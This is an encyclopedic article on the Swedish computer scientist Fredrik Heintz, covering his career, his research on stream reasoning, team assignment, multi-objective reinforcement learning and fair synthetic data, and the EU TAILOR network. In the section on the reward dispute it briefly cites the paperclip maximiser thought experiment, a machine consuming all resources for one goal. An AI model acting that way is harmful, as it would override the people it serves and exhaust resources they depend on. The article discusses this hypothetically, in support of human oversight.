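# Fredrik Heintz: Academic Career, Research and Work on Trustworthy AI in Sweden and Europe

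## Education, university posts and honours

Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden, where he works on artificial intelligence. He is best known outside Sweden for coordinating TAILOR, a research network of 54 partners in 20 countries. The European Union funded the network from 2020 to 2024 to develop the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. He sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and on the commission that proposed national AI measures to the Swedish government. Since January 2025 he has co-directed the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large, privately funded Swedish research programme.

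TAILOR stands for "Trustworthy AI Integrating Learning, Optimisation and Reasoning", terms that readers need to follow the rest of Heintz's career. In EU usage since 2019, trustworthy AI means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Machine learning covers methods for deriving a system's behaviour from data, while machine reasoning covers methods for drawing conclusions from explicitly represented knowledge and rules. Optimisation means searching a set of possible solutions for the best one under a stated measure. In his biography on his Linköping University department's site, *Fredrik Heintz, Professor*, Heintz says he is interested in the intersection of machine reasoning and machine learning. For example, a drone may learn from images to recognise a car, but it still needs rules to work out whether the car is breaking the speed limit.

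### Degrees and academic ranks

Heintz has spent almost his whole career at Linköping University. He took his master's degree in computer science there in 2000, in April according to the CV on his staff page, Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz*, and in March according to the biography (perhaps he finished in March and formally received the degree in April). He completed his doctorate under Patrick Doherty in March 2009, with a thesis on software that lets robots reason about what their sensors detect. The Org's *Fredrik Heintz*, a profile aggregator and so a weak source, lists him as working at the university from April 2000, with titles including research engineer and researcher. That would explain the nine years between his degrees.

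In June 2009 he was a visiting postdoctoral researcher with Michael Beetz's Intelligent Autonomous Systems group in Munich. He became a docent in January 2014. From August 2019 to June 2020 he was a guest researcher in Lund University's Department of Communication and Media, an unusual department for a computer scientist. The post was probably connected to a project on AI transparency and consumer trust, which he helped lead and which ran from 2020 to 2024. He also co-supervised two Lund doctoral students over roughly the same years. He became a full professor in September 2021. The dates for Munich, Lund and the docent title come from Heintz's own CV and biography.

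Swedish academic ranks do not correspond exactly to English ones. A doctorate in Sweden nominally takes four years of full-time study. "Docent" is a qualification rather than a job, which a faculty awards to someone who has done substantial research beyond the doctoral thesis and shown the ability to teach and supervise. English texts often translate it as "associate professor", but they also use that title for lecturers, so the English title alone is ambiguous. Professor is the highest teaching post. When ECIU (2020), a network of European universities, announced in April 2020 that the European Commission had selected TAILOR, it introduced Heintz as an associate professor, which fits the dates in his CV. He therefore won the role of coordinating a Europe-wide network more than a year before he became a professor.

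### The division, the lab and the centre

Heintz leads three overlapping bodies at Linköping. One is Artificial Intelligence and Integrated Computer Systems (AIICS), a division of the Department of Computer and Information Science. Some pages shorten the name to "Integrated Systems". Its researchers work on AI and on autonomous systems such as drones. In a Swedish department, a division head normally answers to the head of department for staff, money and the direction of research.

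Heintz also heads the Reasoning and Learning lab, his research group within AIICS. The lab seems to have grown out of a "Stream Reasoning group" in the same division, which an old Internet Policy Review profile, *Fredrik Heintz*, lists him as leading. Stream reasoning means drawing conclusions continuously from data as they arrive, and it remains one of his subjects.

AI4X is broader than either, spanning four divisions according to Linköping University's *AI4X Center of Excellence (LiU-CoE)*. These are AIICS and the divisions for computer vision, for media and information technology, and for statistics and machine learning. Heintz says he became its director in July 2025. That September, Linköping University (2025) presented AI4X as one of four Centres of Excellence, each with SEK 25 million over five years. This is small compared with the outside grants he holds (two national centres that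 he directs have SEK 60 million each), but it isn't tied to a fixed project. When the university asked him what risks the money would let him take, Heintz answered that truly innovative ideas "can't be planned" and that researchers need time to think and discuss together.

He named AI for science as the most exciting area at the time, and he has recently published in it. In 2026 he co-authored a paper in *Science* on using data-driven methods to find and make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials, and another on using deep learning to screen for causes of death in forensic samples.

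### Teaching and the school project

Heintz was responsible for creating and designing Linköping's five-year engineering degree in computer science and software engineering, *Civilingenjör i mjukvaruteknik*, according to his university biography. He now leads the university's continuing professional education in AI, which includes responsibility for *Elements of AI*, a free online course for the general public that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor created. When he joined the government's AI Commission in December 2023, he told Linköping University (2023) that Sweden had "to raise the lowest level" of understanding of AI in society, and cited the course as a start. He also wanted all university courses, including non-technical ones, to cover relevant AI knowledge.

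His work in schools is much better documented. Between 2014 and 2017, Heintz and Linda Mannila, a colleague at Linköping, tried to bring computational thinking to every pupil in the city's comprehensive schools. The term refers to a set of problem-solving habits: breaking a problem into parts, finding patterns, choosing a representation and writing out the steps. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, contributed SEK 2.1 million (Vinnova, *Developing a model for computational thinking for grades 1-9 in Sweden*). The timing was good, because in March 2017 the government decided to add programming to the national curriculum by autumn 2018. Some people in the Swedish debate wanted this to train future programmers. In *Computational Thinking for All*, Heintz and Mannila (2018) argued instead for skills that would be useful in any kind of work.

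They began in spring 2015 with three three-hour workshops for ten teachers the municipality had picked. Each teacher was to run at least three activities in class. One devised a treasure hunt in which pupils received a grid map of the school yard and instructions such as "turn 270 degrees to the right", and had to calculate where the treasure lay before walking the route. More than 300 pupils took part in activities of this kind. The teachers were positive and reported that usually quiet pupils became more engaged than normal. But as far as Heintz and Mannila could tell, none of the teachers developed further activities after the pilot.

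The second stage was an attempt to fix that across a city. Linköping had 50 schools and about 14,000 pupils in grades 1 to 9, and the goal was for 80% of the pupils to do at least one computational thinking activity a month. The plan was to train at least one teacher from each school, who would then train colleagues, while a support group in the municipal administration kept the project running. About 30 teachers joined in spring 2016. By that autumn, after the city's head of education wrote to all the schools, about 70 teachers from more than 40 schools were taking part. Around 40 of them usually attended the half-day workshops. The support group was never formed, and the municipality changed its representative three times in three years.

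The only firm figures on how many pupils this reached come from Bebras, an international contest built on short computational thinking tasks. Linköping had 1,277 entrants in grades 2 to 9 in 2015 and 3,756 in 2016, more than 40% of all Swedish entrants in those grades. In 2017 entrants fell to 2,209, and the number of schools dropped from 47 to 30. Schools seem to have liked the tasks but not the contest. Heintz and Mannila conclude that they reached more than 80% of the schools and at least 30% of the pupils, "probably significantly more". The 30% figure is slightly high, since 3,756 out of 14,000 is 27%. More importantly, the original goal was a monthly activity, which entries in a yearly contest do not measure. Heintz and Mannila concede that the goal was too optimistic.

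Heintz and Mannila's diagnosis is probably the most useful part of the paper. Training teachers was fairly cheap, and most trained teachers used the material with their own classes. Getting them to pass it on to colleagues was much harder, because they lacked the time and had no mandate from their principals; some schools had no principal at the time. Heintz and Mannila write that if they ran the project again, they would first secure the school leaders' commitment.

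They also noticed that teachers who had learned Scratch, a language in which children program by snapping coloured blocks together, felt that they could program but could not really follow the same ideas in a text-based language such as Python. A seminar on the computer science behind Scratch was too complex for them. An easier exercise, writing a Python function that returns the larger of two numbers, went better, though it was still a large step up from Scratch.

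The paper, largely an account of a missed target, won the 2018 best paper award for experience reports and tools at SIGCSE, the main American conference on computing education. In *Introducing programming and computational thinking in grades 1–9*, Mannila and Heintz (2023) later compared how different countries had introduced these subjects and found no clear evidence that any one method was preferable. In 2026 Heintz and Rex Bringula, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, published a model for teaching programming to students who have access to language models. Heintz's CV also lists a 2019 prize from Linköping University for outstanding teaching.

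### Honours and research record

Heintz is a fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), which has about 1,300 elected fellows from research, business and the public sector. The academy's divisions propose candidates and its assembly makes the final choice. The year of his election is uncertain. His CV gives neither a year nor a citation, and he is not among the new fellows in IVA's annual report, *Verksamhetsberättelse 2022*, or on the lists it published in December 2023 and December 2024. This suggests that he was elected before 2022 or after 2024. ELLIIT, a research collaboration that has funded several of his projects, describes him in its profile *Fredrik Heintz* as both a fellow and the coordinator of TAILOR, which ended in 2024. This slightly favours the earlier date, but the profile may have been only partly updated.

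Since November 2022 he has held a Sweden–Brazil professorial chair in AI and autonomy. In this role he works with Brazilian institutions including the aeronautics institute ITA and the universities of São Paulo and Campinas.

His CV lists four awards for papers. Two are best student paper awards that Fredrik Präntare, then his doctoral student, received in 2018 and 2020 for joint work with Heintz on dividing agents into teams and assigning the teams to tasks. The other two, which Heintz received as a co-author, are the SIGCSE prize with Mannila and a best paper award at the 2019 Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop for work on training simulations.

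On 2 December 2026, Heintz's CV listed nine completed doctoral theses under his supervision and 15 in progress. The names listed suggest that he was main supervisor for five of the nine and co-supervisor for the other four. Six of the current doctoral students started in 2026. He had also supervised over 90 master's theses and 13 postdoctoral researchers, five of whom were still in post.

The same CV lists more than 40 journal articles and 100 conference papers, with 8,994 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 38, meaning that 38 of his publications have at least 38 citations each. The rest can have at most 38 citations each, so the top 38 must account for more than half of the total.

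### Posts in December 2026

Several profiles of Heintz are out of date. WASP's *Fredrik Heintz* still lists him as director of the programme's graduate school and of its education programme, WASP-ED, but he has left both posts. An older copy of Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz, Professor* also lists him as president of the Swedish AI Society, another former post. The current staff page includes the AI Commission among his present roles, although the government had planned for the commission's work to end in July 2025. The page does not yet list the Robotics Institute of Sweden, whose leader the university named on 2 December in *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026).

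With those corrections, his posts are as follows. Where a line has no date, his CV gives none.

- Professor of computer science, Linköping University, since September 2021
- Head of AIICS
- Head of the Reasoning and Learning lab
- Director of AI4X, since July 2025
- Co-director of WASP, since January 2025
- Holder of the Sweden–Brazil chair in AI and autonomy, since November 2022
- Coordinator of TrustLLM, an EU project to build open and factual language models, 2023–2026
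- Vice President for AI Research at Adra, the private side of an EU partnership on AI, data and robotics
- Member of the scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office, since 2026
- Director of RESIST, a national research centre on cyber-resilient AI, since May 2026
- Director of CHASS, a national research centre on drone swarms, since September 2026
- Leader of the new Robotics Institute of Sweden, announced on 2 December 2026

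## Research on reasoning, team formation and learning with several goals

### DyKnow and reasoning over streams

Heintz's biography gives the example of a drone working out whether a car is speeding. The drone needs facts such as "car 3 is on road 2, doing 70 km/h", but its sensors deliver noisy and incomplete numbers. Planning and reasoning programs expect definite statements about named objects. In his doctoral thesis, *DyKnow*, Heintz (2009) called this mismatch the sense-reasoning gap. DyKnow is a general software layer for bridging it, so that engineers don't have to improvise new connecting code for every robot.

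The basic unit in DyKnow is a stream, a sequence of time-stamped values. A process takes in streams and produces a new one at a higher level of abstraction. For example, one process could find car-like shapes in camera images, and another could convert their positions in the image into positions on a map. A third could link those positions to a lasting object named "car 3", a step known as anchoring. One reasoning program then searches the results for patterns of events over time, such as traffic situations at a junction, and another checks timed rules.

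Checking a timed rule requires a series of states, which are snapshots of all the values used in the rule. Creating these states is harder when sensors report at different times. In Heintz's example, a drone must not lower its winch while it is moving. Its speed and winch sensors each report every 100 time units, but 50 units apart. DyKnow can create a new state whenever either value arrives, reusing the latest value of the other, or it can wait until both have arrived. The first policy yields more states from the same data. Heintz left the choice to the application.

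Now take the rule "if altitude falls below 10 m, it must be back above 10 m within 5 seconds". This is an illustration, but the thesis's logic can express it directly:

always (altitude < 10 → eventually, within [0, 5] seconds, altitude > 10)

The program checks it by a method called progression. When a state arrives, the program evaluates whatever the rule requires of that moment and rewrites the rest as a new formula for the next state. It never has to go back over old data. With one sample a second, it would run like this:

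| Second | Altitude | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 m | The rule itself |
| 1 | 9 m | The rule, and a climb above 10 m by second 6 |
| 2 | 8 m | The same |
| 3 | 11 m | The rule itself |
| 4 | 9 m | The rule, and a climb above 10 m by second 9 |
| 5 to 8 | 7 to 8 m | The same |
| 9 | 9 m | Nothing, because the drone has broken the rule |

The low reading at second 2 creates another deadline, at second 7. But a climb that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, so the program can drop the later deadline and keep the formula short. (The procedure as printed in the thesis would return "false" one sample late, at second 10, when it finds that the time window has closed.) A rule that begins with "always" can't be found true during a flight, because a later reading could still break it.

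In one of Heintz's examples, a drone picks up a box with an electromagnet. The box should attach within 5,000 milliseconds and then stay attached for at least 1,000, because the magnet may grip briefly and fail. If the drone breaks such a rule, it cancels its plan, hovers, carries out any emergency procedure and plans again from its new situation. People choose most of the rules, because a drone that compared every prediction with every measurement would stop a mission when its altitude was 4.984 m instead of 5 m.

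Replanning worked in simulation, where DyKnow could get a dropped box's location from the simulator. Heintz had not yet tested how a real drone would find the box during replanning, a considerable limitation for a thesis about the gap between sensing and reasoning.

Björn Wingman, a research engineer, programmed the progression engine. Two papers by Heintz, Jonas Kvarnström and Heintz's supervisor, Patrick Doherty, also describe the planning and monitoring system; Heintz is second author of one and third author of the other. His own contribution is clearest in DyKnow, where he is first author of nearly all the papers behind the thesis. *Stream-Based Reasoning in DyKnow*, by Heintz, Kvarnström and Doherty, later presented all of this work as stream reasoning at three levels: a language for specifying streams, the recognition of complex events, and the checking of timed formulas.

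Heintz continued this research with Daniel de Leng, one of his doctoral students. In a 2016 paper listed in AIICS's *Conference and Workshop Publications*, they extended DyKnow to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform for robots. Their 2018 and 2019 papers deal with checking timed rules when the states are incomplete or uncertain, which the original method did not handle well. De Leng is first author on all three.

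### Dividing agents among tasks

Heintz's second line of research is about forming teams and assigning them to tasks. A hospital, for example, may need teams of doctors and nurses for several patients. The best team depends on the patient, so a manager who forms the teams before assigning patients may match them poorly. Präntare and Heintz (2020) solved the two problems together in *An anytime algorithm for optimal simultaneous coalition structure generation and assignment*. Heintz now calls the area utilitarian combinatorial assignment. "Utilitarian" means that only the total value counts, not how evenly it is distributed.

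There are n agents and m tasks. A function v gives the value of any team C on any task t. The aim is to split the agents into teams C₁ to Cₘ, one for each task, so as to maximise

v(C₁, t₁) + v(C₂, t₂) + … + v(Cₘ, tₘ)

Each agent belongs to exactly one team, and a team may be empty. Since each of the n agents can go to any of m tasks, there are mⁿ possible assignments, or about 95 trillion with 20 agents and 5 tasks. The 2020 algorithm exploits the fact that the list of team values is much shorter, with m × 2ⁿ entries, or about 5.2 million in this example.

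The algorithm first groups the assignments by team size. For example, one group contains every assignment that gives task 1 three agents and task 2 two agents. For 20 agents and 5 tasks, the 95 trillion assignments fall into 10,626 groups. The algorithm then calculates limits on the value of the assignments in each group without building any of them. If the best three-agent team for task 1 is worth 9 and the best two-agent team for task 2 is worth 8, no assignment in that group can be worth more than 17. The true maximum may be lower, since both teams may need the same agent. If the algorithm has already found an assignment worth 18, it can skip the whole group.

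Each group also has a lower limit, because its best assignment must be worth at least as much as its average one, which can be calculated from the average team values. The algorithm discards any group whose upper limit is no higher than the lower limit of another. It searches the most promising groups first, because a good early answer lets it discard more of the rest. If stopped early, this "anytime" algorithm returns its best answer so far and a bound on how far that answer can be from the optimum.

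Präntare and Heintz compared their algorithm with CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimisation software. On problems with 16 agents, 8 tasks and uniformly random values, their algorithm needed about 1% of CPLEX's time. With more than 18 agents, CPLEX always ran out of memory.

They also tried it in *Europa Universalis 4*, a commercial strategy game in which computer players have to distribute armies among regions. Over 13,922 problems, with up to 8 armies and 35 regions, it found the best assignment every time within one frame of the game, about a twentieth of a second. On average, it took 0.24% of the time of the developers' own search and improved the value of the solution by 565%. These values come from the developers' own scoring function, which estimates how good a deployment is, so the improvement doesn't show whether the computer players won more wars.

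The weakness of the 2020 algorithm was its worst case. If the limits happened to be uninformative, nothing guaranteed that it would avoid checking all mⁿ assignments. Präntare and Heintz (2021), in *Hybrid Dynamic Programming for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*, addressed this by storing partial results. Suppose tasks 4 and 5 have taken six of the 20 agents. The best way to divide the other 14 among tasks 1 to 3 is the same however the six were split, so the program needs to calculate it only once. If w(U, k) is the best value obtainable from dividing a set of agents U among the first k tasks, then

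w(U, k) = the maximum, over every team C within U, of v(C, tₖ) + w(U without C, k − 1)

This takes on the order of m × 3ⁿ steps. For 20 agents and 5 tasks, that is about 17 billion, roughly 5,000 times fewer than 95 trillion. But the method gives no answer until it finishes, so Präntare and Heintz combined it with the earlier pruning. In results they published in 2021, the hybrid took roughly 3 seconds on problems with 18 agents, 8 tasks and normally distributed values, while CPLEX and their 2020 algorithm each took roughly 3 minutes. The hybrid's run times also varied less. In 100 runs with 14 agents, its slowest run took 0.23 seconds, compared with 3.26 seconds for the 2020 algorithm.

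Exact methods for dividing agents into teams are impractical with a thousand agents, since even reading the values of all possible teams would be impossible. Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021), in *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, proved the problem NP-complete, which means that nobody expects a fast exact method for every case. They then used fast approximate methods that don't guarantee an optimum, for example adding each agent to the team where it contributes most and then moving agents one at a time as long as the total value improves. With a thousand agents and uniformly random values, their best method reached 99.5% of the expected optimum within seconds, while the exact solvers found no usable answer.

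That figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. In the benchmark, each team's value is an independent random number, so good teams are spread among all the possible teams. Real teams that differ by one member tend to have similar values, and some tasks need a whole group before any member is useful. Präntare and colleagues describe a case where adding agents one by one can fail arbitrarily badly, because every team loses value as it grows except the team of all agents, which has enormous value. They couldn't rerun their tests on the data from the strategy game because a non-disclosure agreement covered it.

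Heintz is second author on the two papers with Präntare alone and last on the third. He was Präntare's main supervisor, according to WASP's *PhD Defense* (2024), which announced Präntare's thesis defence on 28 May 2024. The idea of combining the two problems goes back at least to Präntare's 2017 master's thesis, which was already about a strategy game. Präntare seems to have been the main author of the algorithms, and Heintz the supervisor who obtained the funding and helped to develop the area.

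### Training opponents that an instructor can adjust

The third line of research began with pilot training. A pilot in a simulator needs opponents and teammates, and computer-generated ones are useful only if their behaviour suits the lesson. Heintz worked on this with Johan Källström of the aerospace company Saab and supervised Källström's doctorate until December 2023.

They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible. The designer normally combines all the goals into a single reward formula before training. For example, a simulated enemy pilot might gain reward for pressing an attack and lose it for taking risks. If the instructor later wants a more cautious enemy, the designer has to change the formula and retrain the agent.

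Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores separate. The agent learns how to behave under many trade-offs between attack and safety, and the instructor picks one afterwards. In his WASP profile, Heintz says that such agents can adapt their behaviour while running "without further training", and that this is the basis for systems in which people train both against and alongside the agents. AIICS lists joint papers on adjustable simulations in 2019, air combat in 2020 and agents whose goals change over time in 2023. Källström is first author on all of them and Heintz is last.

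### The dispute over scalar reward

This work drew Heintz into an argument with David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind, who are among the best-known researchers in the field. Their 2021 paper "Reward is enough" proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, and that maximising reward could lead to artificial general intelligence. By reward they meant a single number (a scalar).

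Silver and his co-authors make a stronger argument than their title suggests. If an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects, doing this really well may require it to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company. Nobody has to list those abilities in advance, because a rich enough world makes them all useful for even a simple goal. They also answered people who work with several goals, writing that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals and that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases too.

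*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputed both points. Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia led the paper. Källström is third of its twelve authors and Heintz eighth, so Heintz probably contributed to the argument more than he shaped it, though he gives its main point as his own view in the WASP profile.

Their central technical objection is that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Since at least one of the weights must be one half or more, the first or third total is always at least 5. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced policy, even though neither of the other policies beats it on both goals.

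However, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme policies scores (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. The example therefore matters only if each individual run has to be balanced. This is often the case. For example, a self-driving car that is very safe on half its trips and very fast on the others doesn't balance safety and speed on any single trip.

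A single number can also work if it is calculated non-linearly. If each policy is scored by its worse result, the three get 0, 4 and 0, so the balanced policy wins. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and the worse results on each step may not add up to the worse result overall. An agent that earns (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next has a total of (1, 1), so its worse result overall is 1. The worse result on each step is 0, and those add up to 0. The designer can fix this by letting the agent see its running totals and rewarding it whenever the lower one rises. The reward is still a scalar, but it now depends on the agent's history as well as its current situation. Pitis, Bailey and Ba state a similar conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, "Rational multi-objective agents must admit non-Markov reward representations", where "non-Markov" means depending on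 the past in this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites the paper alongside "Reward is enough".

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict priority of safety over speed, where speed only breaks ties. This is correct when both quantities vary continuously, but if the list of outcomes is finite, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

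They also reverse Silver's argument about generality. A single reward is a special case of several rewards, so the multi-objective method is more general. It also handles change better, because an agent that has only seen a combined score has no basis for adapting when the weights shift, while one that has learned about each component can switch almost at once. Källström and Heintz wanted this property for their simulators, and I think it holds up against the objections above better than the claim about weighted sums does.

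The biological evidence supports both sides. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have many separate drives. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the value the brain places on food or water changes with the animal's state. But they accept that evolution produced these animals by optimising for one thing, reproductive fitness, which is close to what Silver and his co-authors claimed. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an artificial agent would have to change its own internal structure to develop separate drives in this way, and that designers would do better to build in several goals from the start. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it is weaker than the claim that scalar reward is not enough.

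Vamplew and colleagues' other main concern is safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They prefer an agent that keeps its goals separate, so that people can see which trade-off it made, review the outcome and adjust the trade-off. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for instance, an agent that has never had to weigh animal safety against production could detect its own uncertainty and ask a human or shut down. Separate goals make such reviews easier, but they don't help much if the designers leave out a goal that matters. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

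### Fair synthetic data and StreamFair

Heintz's more recent work on fairness in synthetic data also involves balancing several aims. Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, for example so that researchers can work without exposing personal details. If the real records reflect discrimination, a faithful copy will reproduce it, so the designer wants data that are realistic enough to be useful but don't carry over the bias.

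In 2023 Resmi Ramachandranpillai, then a postdoctoral researcher in Heintz's group, and Md Fahim Sikder, Heintz's doctoral student, published a method for generating fair synthetic data, with Heintz as last author. FairX, a benchmarking tool that compares models on fairness, usefulness and explainability together, followed in 2024. In 2025 the same group, with de Leng, turned to intersectional fairness, which concerns combinations of characteristics.

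A made-up example shows why combinations matter. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of four groups. It approves 90 young women, 30 older women, 30 young men and 90 older men. The approval rate is 60% for women, for men, for young applicants and for older applicants. A check on sex or age alone would show no difference, yet older women and young men are only a third as likely to be approved as young women and older men.

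"StreamFair: Online Fair Adaptation Under Temporal Intersectional Drift", which Sikder, Ericka Johnson and Heintz published in 2026, deals with the same problem when the data keep changing. "Drift" means that the pattern in the data shifts over time, so a model that treated all four groups equally last year may not do so now. "Online" means that the model adapts as new data arrive, without a complete retraining. Sikder is first author and Heintz, who supervised the doctorate Sikder completed in January 2026, is again last.

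## TAILOR and other European and international work

### The expert group and its guidelines

Heintz entered European AI policy in 2018, when the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI. He told WASP in 2023 that he was invited to apply, which he attributed to being chairman of the Swedish AI Society and director of the WASP graduate school at the time. He most likely sat as an individual expert and did not speak for Sweden. The WASP article calls him "Sweden's representative" in the group, but it also describes the group as independent, and Heintz applied for his place, whereas a government normally appoints its own representative.

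The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. As Heintz (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, summarised them for a lecture audience, they start from the three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical and robust). Four ethical principles follow, based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means openness about what a system can do and why it does it. The principles lead to seven requirements:

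- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

An assessment list then turns the requirements into questions for developers. For example, a developer who accepts that AI should not cause harm still has to decide how to test a medical system on patients unlike those in its training data.

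Some principles are much harder to translate than this. Heintz gave the example of justice in an interview with Linköping University (2022). It could mean giving everyone an equal share of resources, or giving each person what they need to reach the same level. An engineer has to choose between the two to build a "just" system, and philosophers have debated the choice for centuries.

### Building the network

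TAILOR was meant to supply the science that the guidelines lacked. In March 2020 the Commission selected it as one of four networks of AI research centres, which shared 50 million euros with a support project, VISION. According to Linköping University (2020), more than 130 universities and organisations had applied to join TAILOR. Heintz said that he and his colleagues chose partners for their quality, but also tried to cover the necessary range of expertise and all of Europe. Many of the groups that were not chosen joined the network without becoming full partners.

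The idea for TAILOR came from CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers whose members initiated three of the four networks. *TAILOR*, a web page by the Swiss partner ZHAW, calls the project CLAIRE's "proud brainchild". Heintz was well placed to lead the bid because he belonged to CLAIRE's Extended Core Team, and CLAIRE counted 88 of its members among TAILOR's partners.

Sources differ on the number of partners. Linköping University gave 55 in March 2020, while the project later consistently reported 54. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 58 participants, probably because it includes affiliated bodies and at least one participant that left early.

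Heintz's CV gives TAILOR's budget as 12 million euros. Split equally among the 54 partner institutions, that would be about 222,000 euros each, or 56,000 a year, which is less than one full-time researcher costs in much of western Europe. The budget could cover coordination, visits and some research time, but it was too small to combine the partners into a single large laboratory.

The project began on 1 September 2020 and was due to last 36 months. It ran for 48, until 31 August 2024, according to *TAILOR*, a project record from VUB, a Belgian partner. The pandemic probably contributed to the extension, since the partners held no in-person project meetings in the first 18 months.

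In an EU project, the coordinator is the link between the partners and the Commission. The coordinating university passes on the money, collects the partners' reports and answers for delays. According to the WASP article, this work brings little direct scientific reward and can leave researchers with administrative costs, because EU and university rules differ. Heintz thought the contacts and the access to new settings made it worthwhile.

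### Why combine learning, optimisation and reasoning?

The project's objective, published in CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, describes the integration of learning, optimisation and reasoning as "the only way" to achieve trustworthy AI, because none of them is enough on its own.

Each method has a weakness that another might make up for. A learned system handles messy data well, but people often can't tell why it gave an answer. A reasoning program can show its steps and apply a rule the same way every time, but somebody has to write down the knowledge it uses. An optimiser finds the best plan for the figures it receives, even if they are wrong.

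One approach recommended in TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* is "smart predict and optimise", in which developers train a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Simply connecting learning, reasoning and optimisation isn't enough, because a more accurate model can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a delivery company uses a learned model to predict travel times and an optimiser to pick the faster of two roads. The true times are 30 minutes on road A and 32 on road B. A model that predicts 33 and 31 is close on both, but the optimiser then picks road B, the slower one. A model that predicts 20 and 25 is much less accurate, but the optimiser correctly picks road A. Ordinary training would favour the first model, while training on decision quality would favour the second.

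TAILOR pursued this idea through four instruments. The roadmap set out research problems, and five research programmes worked on them. The programmes covered the dimensions of trustworthy AI, ways of combining different AI methods, how agents decide and learn to act, reasoning among many agents, and automated AI, which helps non-specialists choose and configure AI methods. A connectivity fund paid for joint projects and long research visits, including for groups outside the 54 partners. The fourth instrument, network collaboration, included summer schools, shared doctoral training and software for working together.

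The project also produced a Handbook of Trustworthy AI, an online encyclopedia with 30 contributors. Describing it in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council said that researchers lacked common terms and definitions. This is a modest obstacle to cooperation, because a lawyer, a statistician and a roboticist may mean different things by "fair" or "safe".

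### Did TAILOR reduce fragmentation?

At month 18 (the end of February 2022), the project reported more than 100 scientific articles to CORDIS. More than 50 were "A-level" and more than 14 involved two or more partners. The project had also helped organise at least five conferences and run workshops with industry on the public sector, transport and healthcare.

Only about one article in seven was a collaboration between partners. That is not many for a project meant to bring separate groups together, although the pandemic had kept people from travelling and joint papers take time to write. A comparable count for the full four years does not seem to be public. The University of Freiburg, one of the 54 partners, reports four papers with other TAILOR partners, as well as events and an online course on automated machine learning that reached over 2,000 participants, but its results can't represent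 the whole network.

Even a much higher final figure would only partly answer the question. ZHAW describes fragmentation mainly between the machine learning, machine reasoning and optimisation research communities. A paper by two machine learning groups in different countries would count as a collaboration without bridging that gap. A better test would compare how often the partners published across communities before, during and after the project, ideally alongside similar groups outside TAILOR. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the joint papers would have appeared anyway. The case that TAILOR reduced fragmentation therefore rests mostly on its events and contacts.

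### What the roadmap asks for

In 2022, TAILOR presented its roadmap for research up to 2030. The roadmap's main contributors were the University of Bologna and the French institute Inria, so it is not primarily Heintz's work. It sets research directions and is also meant to enlarge the network and bring academia, industry and government together.

For each dimension of trustworthy AI, such as fairness or privacy, the contributors want methods to assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, to repair it if it doesn't, and to design a compliant system from the start. This is probably the roadmap's most practical idea, because methods that work only for new designs would not help companies with the systems they already use.

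On explainability, the contributors distinguish models that people can understand directly from explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. An added explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant what income would have changed the decision. The contributors want measures of how well people understand such explanations and how faithfully they reflect the model. They also want more work on cause and effect, since most learned models pick up only correlations. Existing causal methods struggle with thousands of variables and with hidden factors that influence both the supposed cause and the effect.

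In the part on agents that plan their own actions, the contributors warned of "significant risks of the agent getting out-of-control" and called for human oversight and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They also wanted agents to ask for help both when they cannot do something and when they consider a decision questionable or unethical.

A separate late section covered foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The contributors explained that these models had gained momentum since the TAILOR proposal was written. The project had therefore designed its five research programmes before foundation models came to dominate the field.

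The contributors also acknowledged that their questionnaire to the research leaders had brought in too few contributions for a complete roadmap, so they gathered ideas in workshops instead. They conceded that their priorities and timing were "not yet perfect" and promised a clear plan in a second and final version. A funder would need the ranking of priorities most, because there are far more worthwhile problems than any budget could cover. In December 2024, after TAILOR had ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented the document as the first version.

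### The thesis after the rise of large language models

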